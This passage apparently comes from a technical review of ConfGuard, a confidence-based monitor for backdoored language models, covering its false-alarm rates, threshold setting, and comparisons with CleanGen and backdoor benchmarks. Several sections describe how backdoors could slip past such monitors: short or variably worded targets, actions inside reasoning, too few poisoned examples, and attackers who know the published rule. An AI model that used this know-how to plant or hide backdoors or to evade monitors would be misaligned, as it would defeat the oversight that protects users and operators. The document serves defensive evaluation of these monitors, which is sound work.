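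| DeepSeek | 1.01 / 2.10 / 47.25 | 3.10 / 3.86 / 4.27 | 2.63 / 11.03 / 37.02 |

The two highest false-alarm rates, 60.12% for Qwen on CommonsenseQA and 47.25% for DeepSeek on SIQA, both came from the rare-word trigger with the URL sentence. With Llama on SIQA, the rate was below 1% in 12 of the 15 combinations of trigger and target.

ConfGuard's FPRs are steadiest on UltraChat, but they are not lowest there. All 45 UltraChat settings have an FPR of at least 3%. Wang and colleagues describe the UltraChat rates as extremely low and say ConfGuard does best on this dataset, suggesting that the dataset's varied answers contain more branch points.

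### What short template answers do to the rate

The clean training answers in SIQA and CommonsenseQA all follow the short template described earlier. If the chosen option is a single token, the whole answer is five tokens long, or six with the end marker, which is about half the run that ConfGuard needs to raise an alarm. A model that keeps to this template therefore cannot cause a false alarm, however certain it is, unless the option is at least about six tokens long.

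Where the rate is high, the model was probably writing something else, perhaps repeating itself after failing to stop, or writing part of the attacker's string. The second possibility fits the leak described earlier, in which the Llama model with the rare-word trigger and the script target answered nearly every CommonsenseQA question with the download command, leaving only 29 answers to count as clean.

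The same calculation shows a leak for two more of the five triggers. For the Bible style, the FPRs of ConfGuard, ONION and CleanGen were 2.58, 7.74 and 31.61%, which are 4, 12 and 49 out of 155. For the Shakespeare style, they were 21.95, 14.63 and 39.83%, or 27, 18 and 49 out of 123. The true positive rates (TPRs) of all three defences fit the remaining 2,287 and 2,319 cases, respectively. So ConfGuard's average FPR of 7.77% on CommonsenseQA comes mostly from the models with the rare-word and Shakespeare triggers, which answered about 90% or more of the ordinary questions with a shell command. Together, these two models produced 31 false alarms in 152 answers.

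The syntactic trigger shows no such leak. Its figures are consistent with one false alarm in 1,233 answers, about what one would expect from the length of the template. ConfGuard has almost nothing to misclassify when a working model answers these two datasets, so they are a poor guide to its false alarm rate on an assistant that writes paragraphs.

### Had Qwen seen the questions before?

Wang and colleagues instead conjecture that Qwen's rates on CommonsenseQA are high because Alibaba had trained it on this dataset or similar data, which would make it more confident on clean questions. But Qwen's earlier training was the same in every test, while its FPR on CommonsenseQA ranged from 3.30% to 60.12% depending on the trigger and target. Familiarity also can't make a six-token answer long enough to contain a run of eleven tokens. And DeepSeek reached 41.37% on the same dataset, with the syntactic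 trigger and the HTML button. A leak like Llama's seems more likely to me, but Wang and colleagues ran only ConfGuard on Qwen and DeepSeek, so there are too few figures to check this.

False-alarm rates in their test on training examples varied similarly between settings, which the averages don't show. In 42 of the 45 settings, ConfGuard flagged fewer than 7% of the training examples. The other three settings all used multiple-choice datasets, and their rates were 10.63%, 13.41% and 32.39%. The highest rate was for the poetry trigger with the URL sentence on CommonsenseQA, where ConfGuard flagged 21.86% of unseen test questions, so it flagged training questions about one and a half times as often. With the Shakespeare trigger and the script, it flagged 21.95% of test questions but no training examples.

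Wang and colleagues conclude that training exposure does not affect ConfGuard, but the CommonsenseQA results are too erratic to support any conclusion. The test also can't settle the conjecture about Qwen, because it used Llama and measured the effect of two to five passes during fine-tuning, not of what the model saw before then.

### When triggers are rare

Take the UltraChat averages for Llama and the script, a TPR of 99.3% and an FPR of 5.27%. As triggers become rarer than in the tests, the number of correct alarms shrinks but the number of false ones does not. Out of a million queries:

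| Share of queries that set off the backdoor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 496,500 | 26,350 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,930 | 52,173 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 52,700 | 0.2% |

If one input in 10,000 were an attack, an operator would have to look through more than 500 alarms to find one attack. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct. Even at 0.08%, the rate for the syntactic trigger on CommonsenseQA, the monitor would raise about eight false alarms for each true one.

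The trigger frequency of one in 10,000 is an assumption. If the trigger is a common word such as "Trump", it might appear much more often, and if it is a string that only the attacker knows, it might appear a few times a year. If the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false.

How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. A service that cuts off every flagged answer would fail about one user in 19, which is too many for most chatbots. A service that sends flagged answers to human reviewers would need about 880 hours of work per million queries, assuming one minute per flagged answer. For an agent with access to a company's servers, a pause before running a flagged command may be a minor inconvenience compared with running an attacker's script.

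An operator could make the alarms easier to review by grouping them by the text that set them off, since a fixed target repeats word for word. Ninety-nine copies of one download command would stand out among 52,700 mostly different passages. Grouping would reveal the backdoor only after several attacks, and legitimate boilerplate would also form groups, but reviewers would need to read each group only once.

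### Longer answers

An operator who wants to catch a command that comes after the default limit of 50 tokens has to keep the monitor running, which gives false alarms more chances to occur. Suppose each stretch of 50 tokens has a 5.27% chance of a false alarm and the stretches are independent. A 1,000-token answer has 20 of them, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0527)^{20} \approx 0.66$$

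The chance of a false alarm is about 20% for 200 tokens and about 42% for 500 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the average rates for the script on the other two models give 54% for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen.

This figure is an illustration, not a forecast. The true figure would be lower if false alarms cluster in certain kinds of chat. For example, if one chat in ten consisted of predictable text and caused all the false alarms, no more than a tenth of the long answers could set one off. The figure would be higher if runs often crossed the boundary between two stretches, or if models grew more certain as they wrote.

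*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses from at each step. It finds that alignment tuning, the training that makes a model helpful and safe, typically cuts this number by a factor of two to five, and can cut it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives the same figures and adds that the branching factor typically declines as an answer goes on. If so, later parts of an answer would contain more near-certain tokens than the first 50, which are the only ones the ConfGuard tests covered.

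A longer context has a similar effect when models predict existing English text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that the share of next tokens that were almost perfectly predictable grew as the models were given more of the preceding text.

### Text that is predictable for innocent reasons

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, are a harder case than the chat models in the ConfGuard tests. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recorded the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B produced while solving competition mathematics problems. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens, and entropy that low guarantees a top-1 probability above 0.99. At least half of the tokens in this ordinary reasoning would therefore have added to ConfGuard's count.

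If those tokens fell at random, a run of eleven would occur in about 1% of 50-token passages, 24% of 1,000-token answers and 94% of 10,000-token ones. Runs are probably more frequent than this in practice, because the most predictable tokens in the study were often word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions, which tend to come in groups.

Other models show the same pattern. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) pooled mathematical reasoning from three benchmarks and found that the distribution of token entropy peaked near zero across seven models. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of reasoning tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and a few transition words accounted for most of it.

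Code is much the same. *EARL* (2025) examined Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and found near-zero entropy almost exclusively on text that the grammar dictates, such as module headers, port lists and white space. Entropy was higher where the model had to decide what the circuit should do. A port list can easily be longer than eleven tokens, though the port names may interrupt the run of low-entropy tokens.

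The false alarm rate may also depend on how common the programming language is. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write code for graphics processors in several forms. On one operation, the mean token entropy ranged from 0.054 to 0.243. A token at ConfGuard's threshold, with a probability of 0.99 on one option and 0.01 on a single alternative, has an entropy of about 0.06 in natural logarithms or 0.08 in bits. Both models were more certain when they wrote CUDA, Nvidia's widely used language, than when they wrote the more specialised TVM IR. The experiment does not establish why, but if the cause is familiarity with the language, a monitor would raise more false alarms on the code that programmers request most.

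Quotations should produce some of the longest runs, for the same reason as the company disclaimer mentioned earlier. A model reciting a standard software licence, for example, may have seen the text thousands of times. Structured output such as JSON, a data format that repeats the same field names in every record, probably produces long runs too. But these are inferences from how the rule works. The entropy studies counted single tokens rather than unbroken runs, so they show that tokens that could contribute to false alarms are common, but not how often false alarms would occur.

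Other monitors face the same problem. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents InertiaGuard, which looks for places where a model changes its answer with very little uncertainty. Concluding sentences and arithmetic in clean reasoning can show the same pattern, so InertiaGuard ignores any passage that does not depend on the image that would contain the trigger. ConfGuard has no comparable second condition.

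Language models predict much ordinary text with near certainty. This makes the false-alarm rates of 20% and 34% that Pang and colleagues measured for ConfGuard on general instructions look less unusual than they do when compared only with the UltraChat results.

### Choosing thresholds without triggered examples

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the probability threshold $P$ or the length threshold $L$, but either change eventually makes ConfGuard miss more attacks. The best $L$ was about 14 on SIQA and UltraChat but about 9 on CommonsenseQA.

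Simple arithmetic helps explain the difference. If each ordinary token has a chance $q$ of exceeding $P$, independently of the others, then the chance that a given run of tokens sets off the alarm is $q^{L+1}$. Raising $L$ from 10 to 14 makes such a run 16 times rarer if $q = 0.5$, but only about a third rarer if $q = 0.9$. On SIQA and UltraChat, false alarms became less frequent as $L$ rose, which suggests that many came from runs barely long enough to count. On CommonsenseQA they hardly fell once $L$ passed 9, so the runs must have been long, as fragments of a leaked command would be.

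The best values also depend on the target. Wang and colleagues varied $L$ with the script as the target. The preprint's rule requires fifteen near-certain tokens when $L$ is 14, but the URL sentence has only around a dozen tokens, so ConfGuard would probably miss it every time. A defender who doesn't know the trigger won't know the target's length either, and can't learn it from clean answers.

Clean answers can be used to limit false alarms. The defender runs the model on ordinary prompts, notes the longest near-certain run in each answer, and sets $L$ so that only a chosen share of the answers exceed it. Zhang and colleagues do the same with InertiaGuard's own score, using 50 clean examples and no triggered data to set the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also takes this approach for a detector called UNMASK, using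 50 clean prompts to set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate and 50 others to test it. It also includes tests on models that have no backdoor.

Fifty clean examples are enough to set the threshold roughly, but too few to set it for a low FPR. If the threshold sits at the third-highest of 50 clean scores, the true FPR could plausibly be between about 2 and 12%. To be reasonably confident that the FPR is below 0.01%, the level at which half the alarms would be right in the example above, a defender would need about 30,000 clean answers with no alarms.

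The clean prompts also have to resemble the real traffic. A threshold set on casual chat would be too low for a coding assistant, and a threshold set on one model may not suit another. Khilar found that the original threshold for the weight-based scanner described earlier wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the scores removed both errors, but it took a test to show that rescaling was needed.

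ConfGuard's FPR depends even on the attacker's poisoning rate. When Wang and colleagues increased that rate, the FPR first rose and then fell. They suggest that the model's confidence on its normal task rises at moderate poisoning rates, then falls as clean examples run short. The FPR was relatively low at low poisoning rates, so ConfGuard might raise fewer false alarms on a model with no backdoor than the main results imply. Adopters could check this on a trusted model before relying on ConfGuard.

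*SAFER*, mentioned earlier as a defence that controls an error rate by design, limits the share of triggered inputs it accepts. This doesn't limit false alarms, because where the scores of triggered and clean inputs overlap, a defence can accept fewer triggered inputs only by rejecting more clean ones. ConfGuard's variants show this trade-off on CommonsenseQA, where the windowed-perplexity rule missed fewer attacks than the unbroken-run rule but raised more false alarms. That may be a good exchange for a bank's payment agent, but in a public chatbot with one attack in 10,000 queries, the windowed-perplexity rule would stop two or three more attacks per million queries and interrupt about 43,000 more users.

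## Which backdoors do the tests leave out?

The 135 combinations that Wang and colleagues tested contain only three target strings. ConfGuard examines only the answer, so changing the trigger from a rare word to the style of the Bible does little to test it, but a different kind of target could matter a great deal. Each string is about a dozen tokens long or more and is identical in every poisoned example. The attacks also rewrite the training responses, so none is a clean-label attack. A real backdoor could differ in any of these ways.

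### How often the model has to see the target

If repetition causes the sequence lock, detection should get worse when the target appears less often. Wang and colleagues checked this by varying the poisoning rate. As noted earlier, only the CommonsenseQA results depended on it. There the true positive rate (TPR) rose gradually from near zero and approached 100% only at a rate of about 15%, more than the 10% in the main tests. (They put the starting point at a TPR of 0% for a poisoning rate of 0%. That point carries no information, because a model without poisoned data doesn't write the target and leaves nothing to detect. The gradual rise is the real finding.)

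These misses are more serious than they may look, because each one is an attack that worked. The tests count an answer as an attack only if it contains the complete target. A model can write the whole command without giving each token a probability near 1, because greedy decoding always picks the likeliest token, and any token with a probability above 0.5 is the likeliest. If every token of a half-learned command had a probability of about 0.9, the model would write the command in full every time while the counter stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation, that too few poisoned examples fail to establish a strong lock.

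The number of exposures explains only part of the difference between the datasets. Their formula gives these counts:

| Poisoning rate | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,002 | 400 | 195 |
| 5% | 5,010 | 2,000 | 974 |
| 10% | 10,020 | 4,000 | 1,948 |
| 15% | 15,030 | 6,000 | 2,922 |

At a rate of 15%, the CommonsenseQA model is exposed to the target 2,922 times. The UltraChat model reaches that number at about 7%. If TPR depended only on the number of exposures, the UltraChat model's TPR should have kept rising up to that rate, but Wang and colleagues report no such rise. Two passes through CommonsenseQA may have been too few, or the leak described earlier may have distorted the figures for that dataset.

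How much the low rates matter depends on how much poison an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A hundred documents were too few to implant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

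They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used in the main ConfGuard comparison. Here the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, behaved the same way.

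Counted this way, the 10% in the ConfGuard tests amounts to many poisoned examples: 3,340 on SIQA, 974 on CommonsenseQA and 800 on UltraChat. If an attacker managed only 250, the rates would be 0.7%, 2.6% and 3.1% respectively. On CommonsenseQA, 2.6% is far below the rate at which ConfGuard became reliable. The figure of 250 comes from pretraining and a different kind of target, so a download command might need more or fewer examples. In its account of the study, Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

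None of this contradicts the frequency argument, which is also based on the number of exposures rather than their share of the data. But neither group directly tested whether a backdoor starts to work after fewer exposures than a sequence lock needs, as apparently happened on CommonsenseQA. It would be more informative to plant, say, 50, 100, 250 and 500 copies of the command among varying amounts of clean data, then report the attack success rate and the TPR together. Wang and colleagues give only the TPR, so we can't tell how many attacks succeeded at the poisoning rates where ConfGuard missed them.

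The tests also leave out training that comes after the poisoning. The ConfGuard tests cover each model straight after the poisoned fine-tuning, but a company that downloads a model may well fine-tune it again on its own data. Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps and saw the attack success rate decline slowly, but they did not track confidence in a fixed string. If confidence falls faster than the success rate, the backdoor will still work for a period after ConfGuard stops detecting it.

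### Short targets

The preprint's default settings require eleven near-certain tokens, and all three test strings are long enough to meet that requirement, though the URL sentence barely is. ConfGuard caught nothing with the three-word target that Pang and colleagues used.

Many harmful outputs are short. A wrong multiple-choice answer takes one token, and telling a driving agent to stop suddenly takes a few. None of the five backdoors on which Li and colleagues tested CleanGen has a fixed target as long as eleven tokens. The injected line of code has about six, the brand name has fewer, and the other three have no fixed wording. The line of code might still raise an alarm if the code around it is predictable enough to complete the run, but that surrounding code could then raise a false alarm when the malicious line is absent.

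An operator can lower the length threshold to cover shorter targets, but this causes more false alarms. If half of all ordinary tokens exceed the probability threshold, a run of five such tokens is 64 times as likely as a run of eleven at any given position. Lowering the probability threshold as well would increase the share of ordinary tokens that exceed it.

### Targets with many wordings

A fixed string is a convenient target output for research because a program can check for it. An attacker may instead want behaviour that has no fixed wording, such as taking a hostile tone towards one politician, writing insecure code, or answering requests that the model should refuse. The poisoned examples for such behaviour vary in wording, which changes what the model learns.

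Suppose that, after a given stretch of text, the poisoned examples continue with word $w$ in a share $q_w$ of cases, and the model gives that word a probability $p_w$. The average training loss at this point is

$$-\sum_w q_w \log p_w$$

and it is lowest when $p_w = q_w$ for every word. With a fixed target, one word has a share of 1, so training pushes its probability towards 1. Now take answers that criticise a politician. After "Her record on the economy is", 30% of them might continue with "poor", 25% with "weak", 20% with "disappointing" and the rest with something else. The model that fits this best gives "poor" a probability of 0.30. To exceed 0.99, a word would have to follow in more than 99% of the examples that share the preceding text. (A model that has memorised individual examples can be more certain than this on the training questions, but that helps less on new ones.)

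Such a backdoor can make every triggered answer hostile and still leave ConfGuard's counter about where ordinary text would. ConfGuard would then flag triggered answers about as often as clean ones, or roughly 5% of the time on UltraChat.

Insecure code poses a different problem because secure code also contains long predictable stretches, and an insecure program may differ from a secure one only in a function name or a setting. ConfGuard might raise an alarm on both, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a flaw.

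Souly and colleagues' targets were open-ended too. In one experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the German text differed from prompt to prompt. In the main experiment, it made the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document ended with 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens, so there was no fixed string to memorise, and a model that had learned the backdoor well would have low confidence in almost every token. Perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, which corresponds to a typical token probability below 0.005. A monitor could easily detect this by checking for a sudden fall in confidence, but ConfGuard checks only for unusually high confidence.

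### What happened when CleanGen faced biased answers

CleanGen doesn't need a run, so it should cope better with open-ended targets, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, February 2026) supports this. The researchers planted backdoors that made Llama 2 models write favourably or unfavourably about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and so can poison any share of the training data, and they tried shares from 5% to 100%.

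They had GPT-5-nano score the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10 and divided the result by ten. The clean seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.13. These are the averages for the negative backdoors on that model, over all topics and poisoning rates, in the simpler of two versions of each attack:

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | The topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
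| Preference training (DPO) | The topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| EmbedX | Chosen words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Composite backdoor | Several words together | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

CROW is a repair method that fine-tunes the suspect model to make its internal activations change more consistently from layer to layer. It did nothing against the strongest attack, while CleanGen brought all five close to the clean score. CleanGen also preserved the models' general ability. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the clean model scored 0.46. The negatively biased models scored between 0.44 and 0.47 with CleanGen, but averaged only 0.29 to 0.40 after CROW, depending on the attack. (The positive backdoors barely worked in the first place. The best lowered the score from 0.13 to 0.10, so they say little about either defence.)

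This was close to the best possible case for CleanGen, because the reference model was the clean original from which Das and colleagues had made the backdoored models. A defender who has that original and knows it is clean could use it instead of the suspect model. The results show that probability ratios can detect a slanted tone, but not how well they do so with a weaker or less closely matched reference. The study used CleanGen to repair answers, so it gives no true or false positive rates to compare with a detector's.

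Das and colleagues did not run ConfGuard, but one of their side results hints at how hard their backdoor might be for it to detect. Before any poisoning, Llama 2 gave the negative training answers an average perplexity of 5.4 to 6.0, depending on the topic. That corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.17 to 0.19, whereas a run at ConfGuard's threshold has a perplexity of about 1.01. Poisoned training would have lowered the perplexity, though they don't report by how much, and an average can hide a short run of near-certain tokens. Still, the model's confidence in these answers would have had to rise a great deal to produce a lock.

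*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ConfGuard on backdoors that remove refusals, with the thresholds loosened to a probability of 0.9 and five tokens. ConfGuard's F1 scores were 0.78 to 0.87 on active backdoors but zero on dormant ones. Some open-ended targets therefore do seem to leave shorter runs of high-confidence tokens.

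### Agents that work in many steps

The download command in the running example comes from an attack on agents, but Wang and colleagues tested it in single answers to quiz questions and chats. An agent plans, retrieves stored documents, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again, so the harmful act may come several steps after the trigger.

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied seven attacks on agents that answered questions, wrote code, used websites or drove a simulated car. Many of the attacks worked well. Those through the agent's memory, for instance, succeeded on average in 78% of cases with GPT models and 55% with Claude models.

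In a small additional study, Feng and colleagues used the analysis from CleanGen to test whether token probabilities could reveal these attacks on agents. The tokens that served the attacker's goal were slightly more probable on average than other tokens, but the difference varied from task to task. A detector that compared the agent's probabilities with those of a reference model did only modestly better than chance. Feng and colleagues suggest that planning, retrieved text and tool results weaken the signal, and that a defence for agents should examine the whole sequence of steps.

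Feng and colleagues cite ConfGuard but did not run it, and there are good reasons not to count their results as a failed test of it, including where the attacks take place. They implemented all seven attacks as changes to a single component of the agent, such as its plan, its stored documents or its tool results. Six of the seven ran on closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights they could hardly have poisoned. There is no reason to expect a model to be locked onto a target it never trained on. It follows the attacker because of text in its input, as in the prompt-based attacks that STAR was built to detect.

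The seventh attack is BadAgent, the source of the download command. The probability study ran it only on open models, where it succeeded in 7 to 27% of triggered cases, far below the 85 to 100% that its designers reported for the server task. The study therefore includes few successful cases of the attack most similar to those in the ConfGuard tests.

Comparing averages is also a weak test of a rule about runs, because we would expect a small difference even from a perfect lock. If ordinary tokens had an average confidence of 0.90 and every token of the attacker's command had 0.999, the difference would be only about 0.1, yet ConfGuard would detect the command easily.

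The study shows that the ConfGuard results are weak evidence about agents in general. Several of the study's attackers aimed to trigger ordinary actions at the wrong moment, such as buying the wrong item or stopping the car. An agent might take the same action, in the same words, for a legitimate reason. Even a monitor that detected the model's certainty would need information about the task to identify the action as wrong.

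### Larger models and models that reason

All three models in the ConfGuard tests have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in their introduction, but they tested an older DeepSeek chat model that answers directly.

Confidence-based defences could work better or worse on larger models. Larger models memorise repeated text more readily, so a lock might form after fewer exposures. They may also predict ordinary text with more certainty, which would cause more false alarms. The experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that greater size does not protect a model from poisoning, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but they don't show how confident a larger model would be in a fixed target.

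Reasoning models change the problem more fundamentally. In the ConfGuard tests, the command directly follows the question, both in training and in use. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in between, and these differ from one question to the next. The command could then follow text that never preceded it in training, and nobody has reported whether the lock would still appear. The default monitor would also stop after 50 tokens, long before such a model reached its answer. An operator would have two options, neither of which Wang and colleagues tested. One is to run the monitor through the reasoning as well, where at least half the tokens may have a high enough probability to count. The other is to start it only when the final answer begins, which would avoid many false alarms but miss a backdoor that acts during the reasoning.

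### Attackers who know about the monitor

Wang and colleagues report no test against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the backdoor with it in mind. All five attacks they tested predate ConfGuard, so the TPRs of 97 to 99% on Llama measure how well it catches attackers who don't know about it.

Even if a defence would have caught 99% of past attacks, the next attacker may have more than a 1% chance of success, because the counting rule and its default settings are public and the attacker can plan around them. When a user is monitoring a dishonest provider, the attacker also controls all of the training, as Das and colleagues assumed. Such an attacker could use methods unlike those in the tests, where attackers only added poisoned examples to a dataset.

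Anthropic points out that defenders have an advantage because attackers must choose their poisoned examples first, and defenders can then inspect the data and the finished model however they like. That advantage is real for a defender who combines several checks or keeps some private, but much smaller for one who relies on a single published rule at its default settings.

Some designers of other defences did try to defeat their own work. Shen and colleagues attacked BAIT, and Rong and colleagues tested Trap on Text against an attacker who varied the wording of the target. A comparable test of ConfGuard would give a capable attacker full knowledge of the rule and free choice of the training data. It would report the TPR for the hardest backdoors to detect, along with their attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The last two figures matter because a backdoor that avoids detection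 but seldom fires, or visibly damages the model, is a much smaller threat. Shen and colleagues found that evading BAIT had drawbacks of this kind, but no one has reported what an attacker would have to give up to evade ConfGuard.

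## Do shared benchmarks and outside reviews fill the gaps?

Shared benchmarks and outside reviews fill the gaps only in part. Several benchmarks run many backdoor attacks on language models under the same conditions, but none includes a confidence monitor among its main defences. Outside reviews and cross-tests of published defences help more, because they show which attacks researchers tend to leave out and how much the results change when someone adds them.

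### What the benchmarks cover

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests both attacks and defences, mostly on models that write free text. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) covers more attacks but no defences. In *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent writes the triggers and poisoned examples, so they read more naturally than text with an inserted trigger such as "cf". The US intelligence research agency IARPA started the TrojAI programme in 2020. The programme had several teams build scanners and tested them on models with planted backdoors.

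| Benchmark | Attacks | Defences | What it measures | Confidence monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorLLM | 8, through training data, weights, internal states or prompts | 7 | ASR with and without the trigger, perplexity | None |
| ELBA-Bench | 12, through light fine-tuning or prompts | None | ASR, clean accuracy, response to false triggers, stealth | None |
| AutoBackdoor | 5, all through training data | 5 | ASR, quality of clean answers, how suspicious the poisoned inputs look | None |
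| TrojAI | Backdoors in image, text and game-playing models, later in large language models | Scanners and repairs | Detection of poisoned models, success of repairs | None among its main detection methods |

TrojAI's two main approaches both judge a whole model. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, analysing the weights is fast but works poorly on large models, while searching for the trigger is slower but was arguably the most successful. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved, so the report recommends combining several safeguards, including filters and monitoring while the model is in use. A confidence monitor could be one of these, but the programme's main results don't show how well it would work. TrojAI's best feature for a fair comparison is its withheld test data, which makes it harder for teams to tune their detectors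 to the test.

ELBA-Bench reports a false trigger rate, the share of inputs with a wrong trigger that still set off the backdoor. This measure would have been useful in the ConfGuard tests. On a set of tweets, a Llama 2 model with a backdoor that should need several trigger words together produced the target output for 100% of real triggers and 99% of false ones. For a simpler backdoor, the figures were 99% and 10.5%. A monitor that raises an alarm when a false trigger sets off the backdoor is correct, but a test that labels inputs by whether they contain the real trigger would count that as a false alarm.

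BackdoorLLM also reports how often the target appears without any trigger. This figure would have exposed the leak in the CommonsenseQA models described earlier.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026) used BackdoorLLM to test a new monitor in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. They took seven data-poisoning attacks from the benchmark. Five appear in the benchmark's own paper, and the other two use syntactic and style triggers, which the ConfGuard tests also used. The monitor examines how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer while it reads the input, and can block a request before the model writes anything. The paper mentions an earlier defence based on output confidence, evidently ConfGuard, but does not include it among the five defences it compares with the new monitor.

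### One repair, very different results

Li, Huang and colleagues ran six of their defences as repairs on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one set of attacks, the trigger made the model write a fixed refusal. In the other, known as jailbreaking, it made the model comply with harmful requests. These are the average attack success rates (ASRs) over five triggers, in per cent:

| Defence | Fixed refusal | Jailbreaking |
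|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 38.0 | 83.8 |
| Pruning | 27.2 | 85.7 |
| Changing the decoding temperature | 18.1 | 83.6 |
| CROW | 4.7 | 85.6 |
| CleanGen | 0.1 | 42.2 |

The undefended rate for jailbreaking, 84.2%, comes from the paper's main attack results. The paper's table of defences gives 96.1%, but the five figures behind that average are identical to those for another task, sentiment misclassification. The lower figure also fits the paper's remark that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes made jailbreaking worse. Measured against 84.2%, every defence except CleanGen was nearly useless on this task.

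Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the tasks partly to the output each attack aims to produce. A fixed refusal gives a defence one stable pattern to suppress, while answers to harmful requests vary. They also suggest that fine-tuning may weaken the model's safety training, which would make jailbreaking easier.

With CleanGen, the poisoned models still complied with 42.2% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. They complied with about a third without a trigger, so CleanGen removed most of what the trigger added. When the backdoor's target was a fixed refusal, the attack success rate with CleanGen was at most 0.13% for each of the five triggers. ConfGuard could also detect a fixed refusal if it is long enough, but the paper's example, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", has only about a dozen tokens and would be borderline.

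In AutoBackdoor, CleanGen did far worse. One backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B recommend McDonald's when asked about fast food, and another made it claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. CleanGen left an ASR of 67 to 76% for the first and 71 to 96% for the second. In its original tests, described earlier, CleanGen had cut the ASR of a backdoor that mentioned McDonald's from 20% to zero.

Li, Li and colleagues attribute CleanGen's poor results to natural triggers and open-ended targets. Neither explains the results well, because CleanGen did about as badly against traditional inserted triggers, and the claim that McDonald's is an AI company has fairly fixed wording. For the recommendation task, a simpler explanation is that a clean model may also name McDonald's when asked about fast food, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities stays low. But a clean reference model should give a low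 probability to McDonald's being an AI company, so CleanGen should have replaced the name. Perhaps the reference model was trained on the same poisoned data, or something else in the set-up went wrong. A benchmark score for CleanGen means little unless the benchmark states which reference model it used.

### The review of 183 defence papers

Abad and colleagues collected papers from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Researchers tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which is much harder. Most tests used dirty-label attacks, and very few included an attacker who knew the defence. The papers almost never reported running time or memory use.

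Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks and 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers). The defences did substantially worse on harder datasets and against stealthy or adaptive attacks than the original papers suggested.

All these experiments used image classifiers, so the scores don't apply to language models. An image classifier has no sequence of tokens over which its confidence could rise or fall. The 73% doesn't cover text defences either, because the review left out language conferences such as EMNLP, where ONION and RAP appeared, and ConfGuard's conference paper came out only in 2026.

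The criticisms of method do apply to ConfGuard. It does better than most defences on one of them, since Wang and colleagues measured both time and memory, though only in one setting. But they did not test a clean-label attack or an adaptive attacker. Their closest equivalents to MNIST are the two multiple-choice datasets, which have short template answers. Abad and colleagues also complain that papers seldom report how a defence behaves when there is no attack, and Wang and colleagues don't report this for their main tests either.

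Good benchmark scores had already proved unreliable for backdoor detectors on text classifiers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that training a backdoor unusually lightly or intensively made it harder to detect in 12 of 18 settings.

### Repairs that work on only one kind of poisoning

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (August 2026) provides the clearest evidence that leaving out clean-label attacks matters. It reports tests of four defences on three models and three datasets, with three kinds of trigger.

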